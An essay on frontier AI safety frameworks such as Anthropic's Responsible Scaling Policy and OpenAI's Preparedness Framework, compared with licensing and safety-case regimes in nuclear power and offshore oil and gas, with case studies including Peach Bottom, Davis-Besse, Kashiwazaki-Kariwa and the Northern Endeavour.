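# Frontier AI safety frameworks without a licence to operate

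## What a licence to operate is, and what AI safety frameworks are

A licence to operate is official permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. The authority that grants licences can also refuse, suspend or revoke them, and can attach conditions. Governments use such licences for work in which one accident could kill many people, such as nuclear power. A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or people losing control of it.

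Companies that run a hazardous technology usually know it better than officials do, so in many industries the company writes its own safety plan. If a nuclear or offshore regulator rejects the plan, the work does not start. Frontier AI developers also write their own safety plans, but the laws that now require these plans mostly oblige developers to publish and follow them. In most places, a company can train or release a model without a regulator's approval.

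### The four parts of a licence

A licence gives its holder permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. The applicant must therefore make the case for permission. The regulator does not have to prove the work dangerous, and it refuses permission if the evidence is unconvincing. The licence carries conditions, and a holder who breaks one is in breach even if no harm results. For as long as the work continues, the regulator can suspend or revoke the licence.

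Ordinary safety law puts the burden on the regulator instead. A workshop may open without asking anyone, and an inspector who thinks it unsafe has to find the fault and order a remedy. Delay under a licence holds up the applicant, who therefore has every reason to answer the regulator's questions quickly, whereas delay under ordinary law leaves people near an unsafe machine at risk.

British regulators call the wider group of such controls permissioning. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, uses it only for significant hazards, such as a chain of events that could cause multiple deaths. According to HSE's *Permissioning and licensing*, work subject to permissioning "can only start or continue" once the regulator has given its consent, a licence, a letter of conclusion, or its acceptance of a safety case or safety report. A safety case is the operator's structured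 argument, supported by evidence, that a given installation or activity is safe enough.

Five arrangements, ordered from weakest to strongest, show the wide range of oversight between a company that answers to nobody and a licensed nuclear reactor.

| Arrangement | What an authority can do before the work starts | Who can change the plan | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan | Nothing | The company | AI developers' voluntary frameworks |
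| Publish a plan and follow it | Nothing, though it can seek a penalty later | The company, which must publish the change | California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI |
| File the plan with a regulator who may object | Read it, question it and step in | The company, which must keep the regulator informed | British sites with large stocks of dangerous chemicals |
| Have the plan accepted before starting | Withhold acceptance, so that work cannot begin | The company, but major changes need acceptance | Offshore oil and gas installations |
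| Hold a licence with hold points | Refuse the licence, set conditions, withhold consent at later stages | The company, within conditions that only the regulator can alter | Nuclear power stations |

A hold point is a stage in a project that the operator may not go past without the regulator's consent, such as loading fuel into a new reactor.

The quickest way to place a regime on this scale is to ask whether work can go ahead if the regulator does not respond. It can where a company only has to file its plan, but not where the regulator must accept the plan or license the activity. Real regimes can be hard to place, as the chemical sites show. Oil & Gas UK's *Control of Major Accidents*, an industry guide, says that operators need no consent but must produce and maintain a major accident prevention policy. Yet HSE discusses the safety reports from the larger sites under the heading of permissioning.

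### What a frontier AI safety framework contains

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Korean internet company Naver. The policies differ more in wording than in content. A developer names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, explains how it will look for them, lists protections and states who in the company decides.

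The frameworks define dangerous capabilities by thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, has four. One concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and another concerns novel ones. The third concerns misaligned AI systems, which have aims their makers did not intend, in high-stakes settings where they have enough access to do lasting damage. The fourth concerns automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories", including cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities, with thresholds called High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels".

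A threshold can need a lot of interpretation. Anthropic counts its research threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research plausibly explains much of the change. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought at the old rate. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective scale then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in one year. The company has to decide what the normal rate is and how much of a speed-up to credit to AI, and both are hard to settle.

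Evaluations test how close a model is to a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a forthcoming model. It based this conclusion on internal tests and expert assessments. Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations and then explicitly determines whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). Anthropic does not fix its tests in advance. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it argues that the benefits of its models justify their risks or explains where the risks are not contained. Outside review of the report is compulsory only if it covers a model past the research threshold and Anthropic judges its own redactions significant, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic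 governance body, asks for a review.

Some safeguards limit what users can get out of a model, and others protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. To prevent weapons misuse, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous exchanges, along with access controls and rewards for people who find ways around them. For automated research, it separates what it recommends for the whole industry from what it commits to itself. It recommends that every developer be able to argue strongly that even well-resourced attackers could not steal or misuse the model. This would probably require security at roughly "SL4", a demanding level defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development activity and examine its models' behaviour systematically. It says it cannot commit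 to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The board and the Trust learn of the decision afterwards, and must approve the report only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already impose similar risks. A third party checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Google DeepMind's arrangements are less detailed. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on the newsletter site Substack, welcomes the April 2026 update overall but calls its new governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on internal judgment.

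### The developer as author, interpreter and editor

On 10 November 2026, while preparing to list on the stock market, Anthropic amended its prospectus to announce that it had met its own research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the amendment, in the technical documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

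METR, an outside nonprofit, had already examined the same question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, it agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR had extensive access to private data and was free to disagree in public, but it could not replace Anthropic's finding with its own, and Anthropic could redact non-public information. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check.

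Anthropic revised the wording of the threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before the date of the models that METR assessed. The July text makes clear that Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic's reason was that it wants to catch the onset of runaway self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define. That reason is respectable, but Anthropic did not need an outside authority to accept it.

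The largest rewrite, version 3.0, came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that general pledge with narrower ones. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. It has not committed to delay in any other situation.

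None of the four later versions, up to July 2026, restored the old pledge. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit and would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic described this addition as a clarification.

Anthropic defended the change as an answer to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the decision because of heightened competition and the lack of effective regulation. Critics saw the change as a broken promise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic could have made its commitment conditional on other companies' behaviour from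 the start, and that moving from an unconditional commitment to a conditional one was a massive change. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some observers now give no weight to any laboratory's commitments. Even if Anthropic is right about competition, the critics still have a practical point, because a pledge that a developer can withdraw is least reliable when competition makes it hard to keep.

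Other developers revise their plans too. OpenAI described its April 2025 rewrite as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) instead emphasised that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026.

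Some revisions tighten the plan. For example, Anthropic's version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. Others loosen it in small ways that a regulator would at least have wanted to discuss. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. The company argued, perhaps correctly, that the shorter interval led to rushed tests.

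A licensee cannot change its licence conditions until the authority that set them agrees. Operators under an accepted safety case have somewhat more freedom to make changes. The *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*, which a 2015 set has since replaced for operations in external waters, define a current safety case as one that HSE has accepted, together with later revisions. The regulations specify which revisions need HSE's acceptance before they take effect.

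Developers still write their own safety frameworks under disclosure laws. OpenAI covers its legal duties in California and the European Union in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes the company's own process for updating and approving it. According to OpenAI (2026), its Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents. In Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic's version contains nothing binding on internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company.

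Anthropic wrote in its policy that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that how dangerous AI becomes depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The frameworks record what developers are willing to do. What does a safety plan achieve when nobody can reject it?

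## Nuclear power: licences, shutdown orders and consent to restart

A nuclear operator's safety case matters because a regulator can reject it before the reactor starts and can stop the reactor afterwards. The American and British systems both work this way, but they differ in how often the operator must seek permission again. That difference largely determines whether the operator or the regulator has the burden of proof when something looks wrong at a reactor.

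### How the United States stops a reactor

The Atomic Energy Act, as set out in the U.S. Code, bars anyone in the United States from manufacturing, possessing or using a "utilization or production facility", a term that includes nuclear reactors, without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a licence "for cause", meaning that it needs a reason.

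Before the NRC modifies, suspends or revokes a licence, it can use section 50.54(f) of the nuclear regulations to make the licensee answer questions in writing and under oath. The licensee cannot insist on a hearing first because, as the NRC has explained, hearing rights attach only to orders. Demanding information takes the regulator little work, since the company has to do the analysis and swear to it, knowing that the NRC may then act against its licence.

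If the answers are unsatisfactory, the NRC can issue an order under section 2.202. The licensee normally has 20 days to respond and to request a hearing. The Code of Federal Regulations also allows the NRC to make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful, but the NRC must give its reasons. The reactor then shuts down before the hearing.

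A company can challenge an order's immediate effect separately from the order itself. *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) amended the NRC's rules to clarify that the agency's staff have the burden of proof in such a challenge. They must show adequate evidence both for the order and for making it take effect immediately. Adequate evidence is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. An applicant must convince the NRC that a reactor is safe enough to run, but once the NRC has granted a licence, it must justify stopping the reactor.

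Partly for this reason, the NRC often uses a gentler tool, the confirmatory action letter, which records what the licensee has agreed to do, such as keeping a reactor shut until the NRC is satisfied with the repairs. The letter requires no hearing or finding of fault. It works because both sides know that the NRC can issue an order if the licensee breaks the agreement.

### Who decides that a reactor may restart

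A shutdown gives the regulator leverage only if the operator cannot restart the plant on its own. The NRC can therefore put a plant under a special oversight panel when it is shut down because of serious safety or management problems. *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (NRC, 2023), known as Manual Chapter 0350, sets out the procedure, and a contents list issued in August (NRC, 2026) still lists this version as current. The NRC sorts plants into columns by performance. Plants in the worst column, "Unacceptable Performance", go to the panel, and officials consider every quarter whether to send those in the next-worst column there too.

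The panel typically consists of about nine NRC officials, including a senior manager from the regional office, another from headquarters and the senior inspector stationed at the plant. They review the plant's performance over the previous year and draw up a restart checklist, with a written justification for each item. The company proposes an improvement plan. The NRC then decides whether the plan is adequate and which repairs the company must finish before restart.

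The panel assesses the plant's safety culture as well as its equipment. It reviews an outside evaluation of that culture, which the company has to obtain, and makes its own assessment. It also considers whether managers are committed to the improvements they have promised. When the company has finished the work, the panel recommends for or against restart in writing. The head of the NRC region makes the decision with the agreement of two senior officials. If the reactor was shut down under an order, restart may need the Commission's approval. The panel usually keeps monitoring the plant for one or two quarters after the reactor starts up.

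The process also burdens the regulator. According to Manual Chapter 0350, one plant under a panel needs significantly more staff time than a normal plant and is likely to affect the work of all four NRC regions. The agency therefore has its own reasons to want shutdowns to be short or unnecessary.

### Peach Bottom: two years for sleeping operators

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down reactor Units 2 and 3 at its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) reports that the agency had received information that month that control room operators had at times slept or left the area unattended. It issued the order after confirming this in the first phase of an investigation. No accident had happened, but the NRC (1988) said it "no longer had reasonable assurance" of safe operation,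 and it blamed plant and corporate managers for failing to find and correct the problem.

The order barred either reactor from restarting until the company had submitted a detailed plan to assure the NRC that it would run the plant safely. The plan that the NRC eventually evaluated was a revision dated 8 April 1988, more than a year after the shutdown. The NRC (1988) told Congress that year that it identifies specific corrective actions in such cases, and a plant stays shut until the operator has carried them out satisfactorily. The NRC modified the order on 26 April 1989, almost 25 months after issuing it, to let Unit 2 start up.

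*Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, examined the Peach Bottom case. The plant had a worse record than most comparable plants. The NRC had issued eight notices of violation between 1970 and 1987, and the company had paid $485,000 in penalties but had not improved enough to prevent the shutdown. During the outage the company found that its maintenance backlog was larger than it had thought, and by March 1989 it had cut it significantly. The NRC held nine meetings with the company at which the public could comment, and began to allow unannounced inspections.

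GAO thought the steps towards restart were reasonable, but it objected that the NRC had no written criteria for what either side should do after a shutdown. Manual Chapter 0350 now addresses much of that complaint. The NRC has been less willing to specify when it would shut a plant down. *Nuclear Regulation*, a separate GAO report with the same main title, records that the agency rejected public shutdown criteria because it believed it already had a formal and deliberative process. This position has some merit, because an advance list of triggers might have omitted sleeping operators, and companies would run their plants just short of the triggers. But without stated triggers, officials have to argue each case afresh against a company that knows exactly what a shutdown will cost.

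### Davis-Besse: the order that nobody issued

In 2001 the utility FirstEnergy owned Davis-Besse, a single-reactor plant on the shore of Lake Erie in Ohio. Early that year, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the plant's nozzles, the metal tubes through which control rods enter the top of a reactor. If such a crack went all the way round, pressure could shoot the nozzle out and the reactor would lose cooling water. In August the NRC used its power to demand information, asking the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it next refuelled Davis-Besse, at the end of March 2002.

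In November NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor by the end of the year. FirstEnergy then offered to bring its refuelling forward to 16 February. The staff accepted and did not issue the order, so the reactor ran for almost seven weeks past the NRC's deadline.

In March 2002 workers repairing the nozzles found a hole in the steel head of the reactor. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, probably for years, and eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick held the pressure. The staff who wrote the draft order were worried about cracks, not corrosion. The order would not have prevented this damage, but it would have prevented seven weeks of operation in which the lining could have burst.

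The NRC's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, reported in December 2002 that the NRC had held back from ordering an early shutdown of Davis-Besse in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost. The report also concluded that the NRC seemed to have informally set an unreasonably high standard, requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant. The law required much less. The NRC had acted at Peach Bottom because it lacked reasonable assurance of safety, and it could have applied the same test to Davis-Besse.

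The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the finding about cost and said the decision was reasonable given what the staff knew at the time. Most of what they knew came from FirstEnergy, which had given the agency false information about the condition of the reactor head and its past inspections. In 2004, GAO found that the staff had relied on a flawed risk estimate and on guidance not written for shutdown decisions. It recommended specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, and the NRC disagreed, as it had in the 1980s.

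Even if Meserve was right about motive, the procedure favoured delay, although the NRC still had the power to act. To issue an order, the staff had to build a case from evidence that the company largely controlled, and the company could contest the order in a hearing. Agreeing on a compromise date required no such case. The financial cost of stopping was also certain and immediate, whereas the staff had to estimate the probability of harm.

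The reactor was already off when the hole was discovered, and within days the NRC sent FirstEnergy a confirmatory action letter that kept it off. A panel under Manual Chapter 0350 took over oversight, and FirstEnergy now had to convince the NRC to allow a restart. The agency approved it on 8 March 2004, just over two years after the reactor had shut down.

The outage cost FirstEnergy about $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity. In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest up to then and about what the outage had cost the company each week. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to settle a criminal investigation. According to the NRC, on 4 January 2006 it also barred David Geisen, a former Davis-Besse employee, from the nuclear industry for five years, with immediate effect. An NRC licensing board, which hears such disputes, later overturned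 the ban, and the Commission upheld the board's decision. The agency had declined to issue an order against the plant four years before it barred Geisen. Its defeat in his case may help to explain why officials prefer agreements to orders.

### Britain: asking again after every shutdown

In Britain, too, nobody may use a site to install or operate a reactor without a nuclear site licence, according to *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The Chief Nuclear Inspector can refuse an application if it has faults that the applicant fails to correct. The applicant has no statutory right of appeal, but it can ask ONR to review its process, seek judicial review or apply again with a better case.

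A licensed company must still stop at hold points that ONR sets as a power station is built and brought into operation. These typically fall at the first safety-related concrete, during commissioning (including when nuclear fuel arrives), and at first criticality, when a reactor first sustains a chain reaction. At each one, the company submits a safety case and waits until ONR has assessed it as adequate.

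ONR sets some of these hold points before any radioactive material is on the site, so that it can raise safety concerns while the design can still change. *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (ONR, 2023) explains that early choices can rule out safer options, and that an operator that has already poured the concrete may argue that the safety benefit of a change no longer justifies its cost.

The licence sets out ONR's powers. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) prints the 36 standard conditions, most of which require the company to make "adequate arrangements" for such things as training, maintenance or emergencies. ONR can approve any of these arrangements, and the company then cannot change them without ONR's agreement.

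Condition 30 covers periodic shutdowns, when the operator stops a reactor for inspection and maintenance at intervals set by its own maintenance schedule. The operator needs ONR's agreement to run for longer and, if ONR so specifies, its consent to start up again. Condition 31 covers shutdowns that ONR orders. If ONR directs the operator to shut down any plant, operation or process on the site, the operator must do so within the time ONR sets, and it always needs ONR's consent to restart.

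The two conditions suit different circumstances. According to older guidance from HSE, which regulated nuclear sites before ONR existed, directions under condition 31 were for major or immediate safety matters. Consent after a periodic shutdown has the advantage of being routine, so inspectors do not have to accuse the operator of anything. Under ONR's guidance, inspectors should confirm that the operator has reviewed what it found during the shutdown, with independent assessment where necessary, and has arranged a formal start-up meeting. An operator that finds an unexplained crack has to explain it before it can restart the reactor and earn money from it again.

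American reactors also stop regularly to refuel, but they normally restart without needing the NRC's consent. Davis-Besse did so in 2000, after workers had photographed rust-coloured boric acid deposits on the reactor head and failed to clean them all off. Under a condition like Britain's, FirstEnergy would have needed consent for that restart. This would not have guaranteed a better result, because an inspector might have missed the deposits or accepted the company's explanation. But the regulator would have had a regular occasion to ask questions, and could have kept the reactor shut down without issuing an order. The British condition would have helped less in November 2001, because ONR, like the NRC, has to issue a direction to make a running reactor stop early.

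Other licence conditions let ONR halt a modification or an experiment on an existing plant. ONR can also have a person removed from a post that controls safety-related operations by notifying the company that it considers the person unfit. It can halt a reorganisation of the company that might affect safety, and the company cannot resume it until ONR consents.

In practice, much of this control is less formal. ONR distinguishes between "primary powers", which are in the licence conditions, and "derived powers", which operators grant it in their own procedures. Failing to comply with a primary power is an offence. Derived powers have no statutory basis, and an email or the minutes of a meeting may be enough to set or lift a hold point. They make regulation quicker and more flexible, and operators respect them because ONR can use its powers under the licence instead. An AI developer could similarly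 promise in its framework to let an outside body decide when to proceed, but that body would have no licence to enforce if the developer broke its promise.

### France and Japan: stopping on suspicion

On 18 October 2016, with winter approaching, France's nuclear safety authority, then called ASN, ordered the state-controlled utility EDF to examine steel parts in five reactors within three months. Checks had shown that certain steam generator components from a Japanese forge could contain too much carbon, which makes steel less resistant to cracking. EDF could not examine the parts while the reactors were running, so it had to shut them down earlier than planned.

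ASN wanted EDF to show that the steel would not fail, though it did not claim that it would. In December it accepted EDF's general argument for the smaller reactors with these parts, subject to checks and precautions at each one, and reactors began to return to service. The episode was costly for EDF and for electricity buyers, since French power prices rose sharply that autumn. It also shows that a regulator can stop several plants at once over a shared defect. This is useful where many installations depend on one supplier, but it means that one decision can remove a noticeable part of a country's electricity supply.

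In 2017, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which the government set up after the 2011 Fukushima accident, approved the safety measures at two reactors of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the world's largest nuclear power station by capacity. The plant belongs to Tepco, the company that ran Fukushima. Tepco later disclosed that an employee had entered the control room on a colleague's identity card, and that equipment for detecting intruders had been out of order. On 14 April 2021 the NRA barred Tepco from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, including loading it into reactors, so no reactor there could start.

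The NRA lifted the ban on 27 December 2023, after more than two and a half years of inspections. Tepco then waited for the consent of the governor of Niigata, because Japanese utilities customarily seek the agreement of local leaders before a restart. He gave it in late 2025, and Tepco restarted Unit 6 in January 2026. If the NRA had only fined Tepco for lax security, the company could have started the reactors as soon as it had paid and the governor had agreed.

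On 13 November 2024 the NRA rejected the safety application for the Tsuruga 2 reactor, its first refusal under the rules it adopted after Fukushima. Those rules forbid important reactor buildings above an active geological fault, and the Japan Atomic Power Company could not rule out that a nearby fault was active and ran beneath the reactor. The NRA had also found that the company had rewritten geological data in its application, which damaged the company's credibility. The burden of proof was on the company, so the NRA could keep the reactor shut without proving that the fault was active.

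The same rule kept another utility's reactors shut down in 2026. In January, Chubu Electric disclosed that it might have improperly selected earthquake data for its application to restart reactors at Hamaoka, on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The NRA suspended its review. The reactors had been idle since 2011 and could not restart until the NRA trusted the application, so the regulator did not need to issue an emergency order or estimate how likely an accident was. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, false information from the operator had helped to keep a reactor running.

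These comparisons make the Japanese system look better than it is in one respect, because the NRA was mostly dealing with reactors that had stood idle since 2011, and leaving an idle reactor off is easier than switching off a running one. Households also pay for idle reactors through electricity bills and imported fuel. The decision on Tsuruga 2 took nine years, and few would defend that pace as a model.

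### The 2025 order to speed up the NRC

Complaints about delay are even stronger in the United States. President Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, noted that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. It criticised the agency for trying to protect the public from remote risks without considering the harm of having less nuclear power.

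Only Congress can repeal the Atomic Energy Act, so under the order a reactor still needs a licence and the NRC may still refuse one. But the order requires the NRC to write rules that give it at most 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor, and one year for an application to keep an existing reactor running. The NRC may exceed these limits only if the applicant is at fault. It charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping the fees the agency can recover.

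The NRC must now decide by a deadline, but it can still reject an application, as it did in January 2022 when Oklo, a reactor start-up, had not supplied enough information about accidents and safety systems. A firm deadline might even encourage quicker refusals of weak applications. Under the old arrangement, a company that answered slowly bore the consequences alone. Now officials also run short of time and money if they keep asking questions, so they will have to decide early which gaps are serious enough to justify a refusal.

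Other parts of the order affect the substance of regulation more directly. The order tells the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. It calls for strict limits on when the agency may demand design changes after construction has begun, the stage at which ONR deliberately keeps its hold points. When the Defense or Energy Department has already tested a design, the NRC is to focus on new risks and not reopen those the department has addressed, so it will have less opportunity to find anything the department overlooked.

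The commissioners who would refuse a licence are also less secure in their jobs. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, who said that the president had given no cause. The inspector general believed that concern for one company's finances had been enough to stop the NRC from issuing an order it had drafted in 2001. A commissioner deciding whether to refuse a reactor today may also have to consider the president's displeasure.

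## Offshore oil and gas: no operation without an accepted safety case

Until 1991, Britain's Department of Energy both sought to increase North Sea oil production and inspected the platforms for safety. It lost its safety role because of a fire on Piper Alpha, a platform nearly 200 kilometres off Aberdeen. On 6 July 1988, the day shift removed a pump's safety valve and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not tight. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms fed the fire by continuing to pump oil into the pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha, and the heat burst the platform's gas pipelines one after another. The disaster killed 167 men, including two rescuers.

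Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published his report in November 1990. A government inspector had visited Piper Alpha the month before the fire, and Cullen concluded that such inspections were too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. The rules mostly specified equipment, so an operator could satisfy them without working out what would happen if a gas pipeline burst near the living quarters.

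Cullen recommended that every operator write a safety case for each installation and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. Large chemical sites on land already had to submit safety reports, but Cullen wanted the offshore regulator to accept the safety case as well as receive it. He also wanted HSE, which had no stake in oil production, to replace the Department of Energy as the offshore regulator. The government agreed to all 106 of his recommendations, and after November 1995 no installation in British waters could operate without an accepted safety case.

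### How acceptance works in Britain

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* now govern most offshore work. For oil and gas, HSE and the Secretary of State, a government minister, apply them jointly.

A company planning a new production platform first sends the authority a description of the design, early enough that it can still change the design in response to comments. The authority must reply but cannot reject the design at this stage, and the company must later explain in its safety case how far it took the comments into account. The safety case is due at least six months before the platform starts operating. The owner of a mobile drilling rig must send a safety case at least three months before moving the rig into British waters to work there.

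The company must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the likelihood and consequences, and taken suitable measures or arranged to take them. It must also show that its management system will keep the installation within the law and that it manages its contractors properly. An independent verifier examines the equipment that safety depends on. The company chooses the verifier but must consider any reservations the verifier raises before declaring to the authority that the equipment and its maintenance are suitable.

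If the authority has not replied by the end of the six months, the platform still may not operate. The regulations are looser for individual wells, which a company may drill after giving 21 days' notice unless the authority objects. Officials therefore examine the whole installation in depth once and do not have to approve each well.

When the authority considers the proposed measures against a major accident insufficient, it notifies the company, which may not operate the installation until the authority decides otherwise. The company can appeal to the Secretary of State, even though the Secretary of State is also half of the authority that made the decision. The decision stays in force during the appeal, so a company cannot delay it by appealing.

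The company must thoroughly review an accepted safety case at least every five years, and sooner if the authority tells it to. If a revision makes a material change, such as moving a platform to a new location, the company normally has to submit it three months in advance, and the revision takes effect only once the authority accepts it.

The authority can also demand a revision of the safety case. It must explain why each change is necessary and give the company at least 28 days to respond. If it does not accept the company's response, it can suspend the safety case, and the installation must then stop operating. This is the offshore equivalent of suspending a licence, but it is slow because the authority must request a revision first.

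Inspectors can act faster under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which covers British workplaces generally. An improvement notice requires a company to correct a breach of the law by a set date. A prohibition notice can immediately stop an activity that the inspector believes risks serious personal injury, and the inspector does not have to show that anyone has broken the law. An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise. Offshore, government environmental inspectors can also issue prohibition notices to prevent serious pollution.

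The regulator can refuse to accept a bad safety case, and it can issue a notice when a platform no longer matches a good one. The 2015 regulations also make it a crime to depart from the safety procedures in an accepted case, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A company has a defence if following the procedure would have endangered people and there was no time to revise the case.

### Acceptances and refusals in Australia

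Australia's offshore regulator is the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority, or NOPSEMA. Companies cannot begin offshore petroleum work until NOPSEMA has assessed and accepted the documents the law requires (NOPSEMA, 2026). These include a safety case for each facility, an environment plan and a plan for managing wells. Operators must revise the safety case every five years, even if they have revised it in between. NOPSEMA can withdraw its acceptance after giving notice.

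Most of this work concerns facilities that already have an accepted case. NOPSEMA's *Annual Data Tables* (2026) record 15 new safety cases and 95 revisions submitted in 2025. Since 2017, operators have submitted 124 new cases and 717 revisions, almost six revisions for every new case. An operator therefore has to return to the regulator repeatedly over a facility's life, as British nuclear operators do after periodic shutdowns.

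NOPSEMA regularly refuses a small share of the documents it assesses. According to its *Quarterly Tables 2025*, the agency completed 224 assessments and 83 safety inspections that year. It accepted 88% of the documents it assessed, which implies about 27 refusals. In the first three months of 2026 it accepted 93% of 46 documents, according to its *Quarterly Tables 2026* (2026). These percentages cover all types of document, not only safety cases, and count acceptance with conditions as acceptance. They leave out documents that companies withdrew before a decision, some of which NOPSEMA would probably have refused. A high acceptance rate could mean that the regulator is lenient, or that companies know what it will refuse and do not submit it, and the percentages alone don't show which.

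### The Northern Endeavour: a halt that bankrupted the owner

The Northern Endeavour had an accepted safety case when NOPSEMA stopped it from producing oil. It was a 274-metre vessel moored in the Timor Sea, about 550 kilometres from Darwin. The two oilfields below it had produced 180,000 barrels a day at their peak, but fewer than 3,000 by 2015. The operator, Woodside, planned to stop production in 2016 and dismantle the site.

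Woodside and its partner instead agreed to sell to Northern Oil and Gas Australia (NOGA), a month-old company whose only director believed the fields could still make money. A NOGA subsidiary held the title to the oilfields, and a contractor, Upstream Production Solutions, ran the vessel and held its safety case. *Review of the Circumstances that Led to the Administration* (Walker, 2020), an inquiry that the resources minister ordered, describes what followed.

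NOPSEMA took its first enforcement action three days after the subsidiary became titleholder, because the company was not properly equipped for an oil spill. Inspectors also raised the vessel's corrosion in 2016, and the contractor could not convince them that it knew how bad it was. In a little over three years NOPSEMA issued two prohibition notices, three improvement notices and four general directions, which are binding instructions to a titleholder. It also asked four times for revisions to safety or environmental documents. The corrosion problem remained in 2019. Walker considered NOPSEMA robust and its decisions well informed, but suggested that better long-term planning might have brought the situation to a decisive point somewhat earlier.

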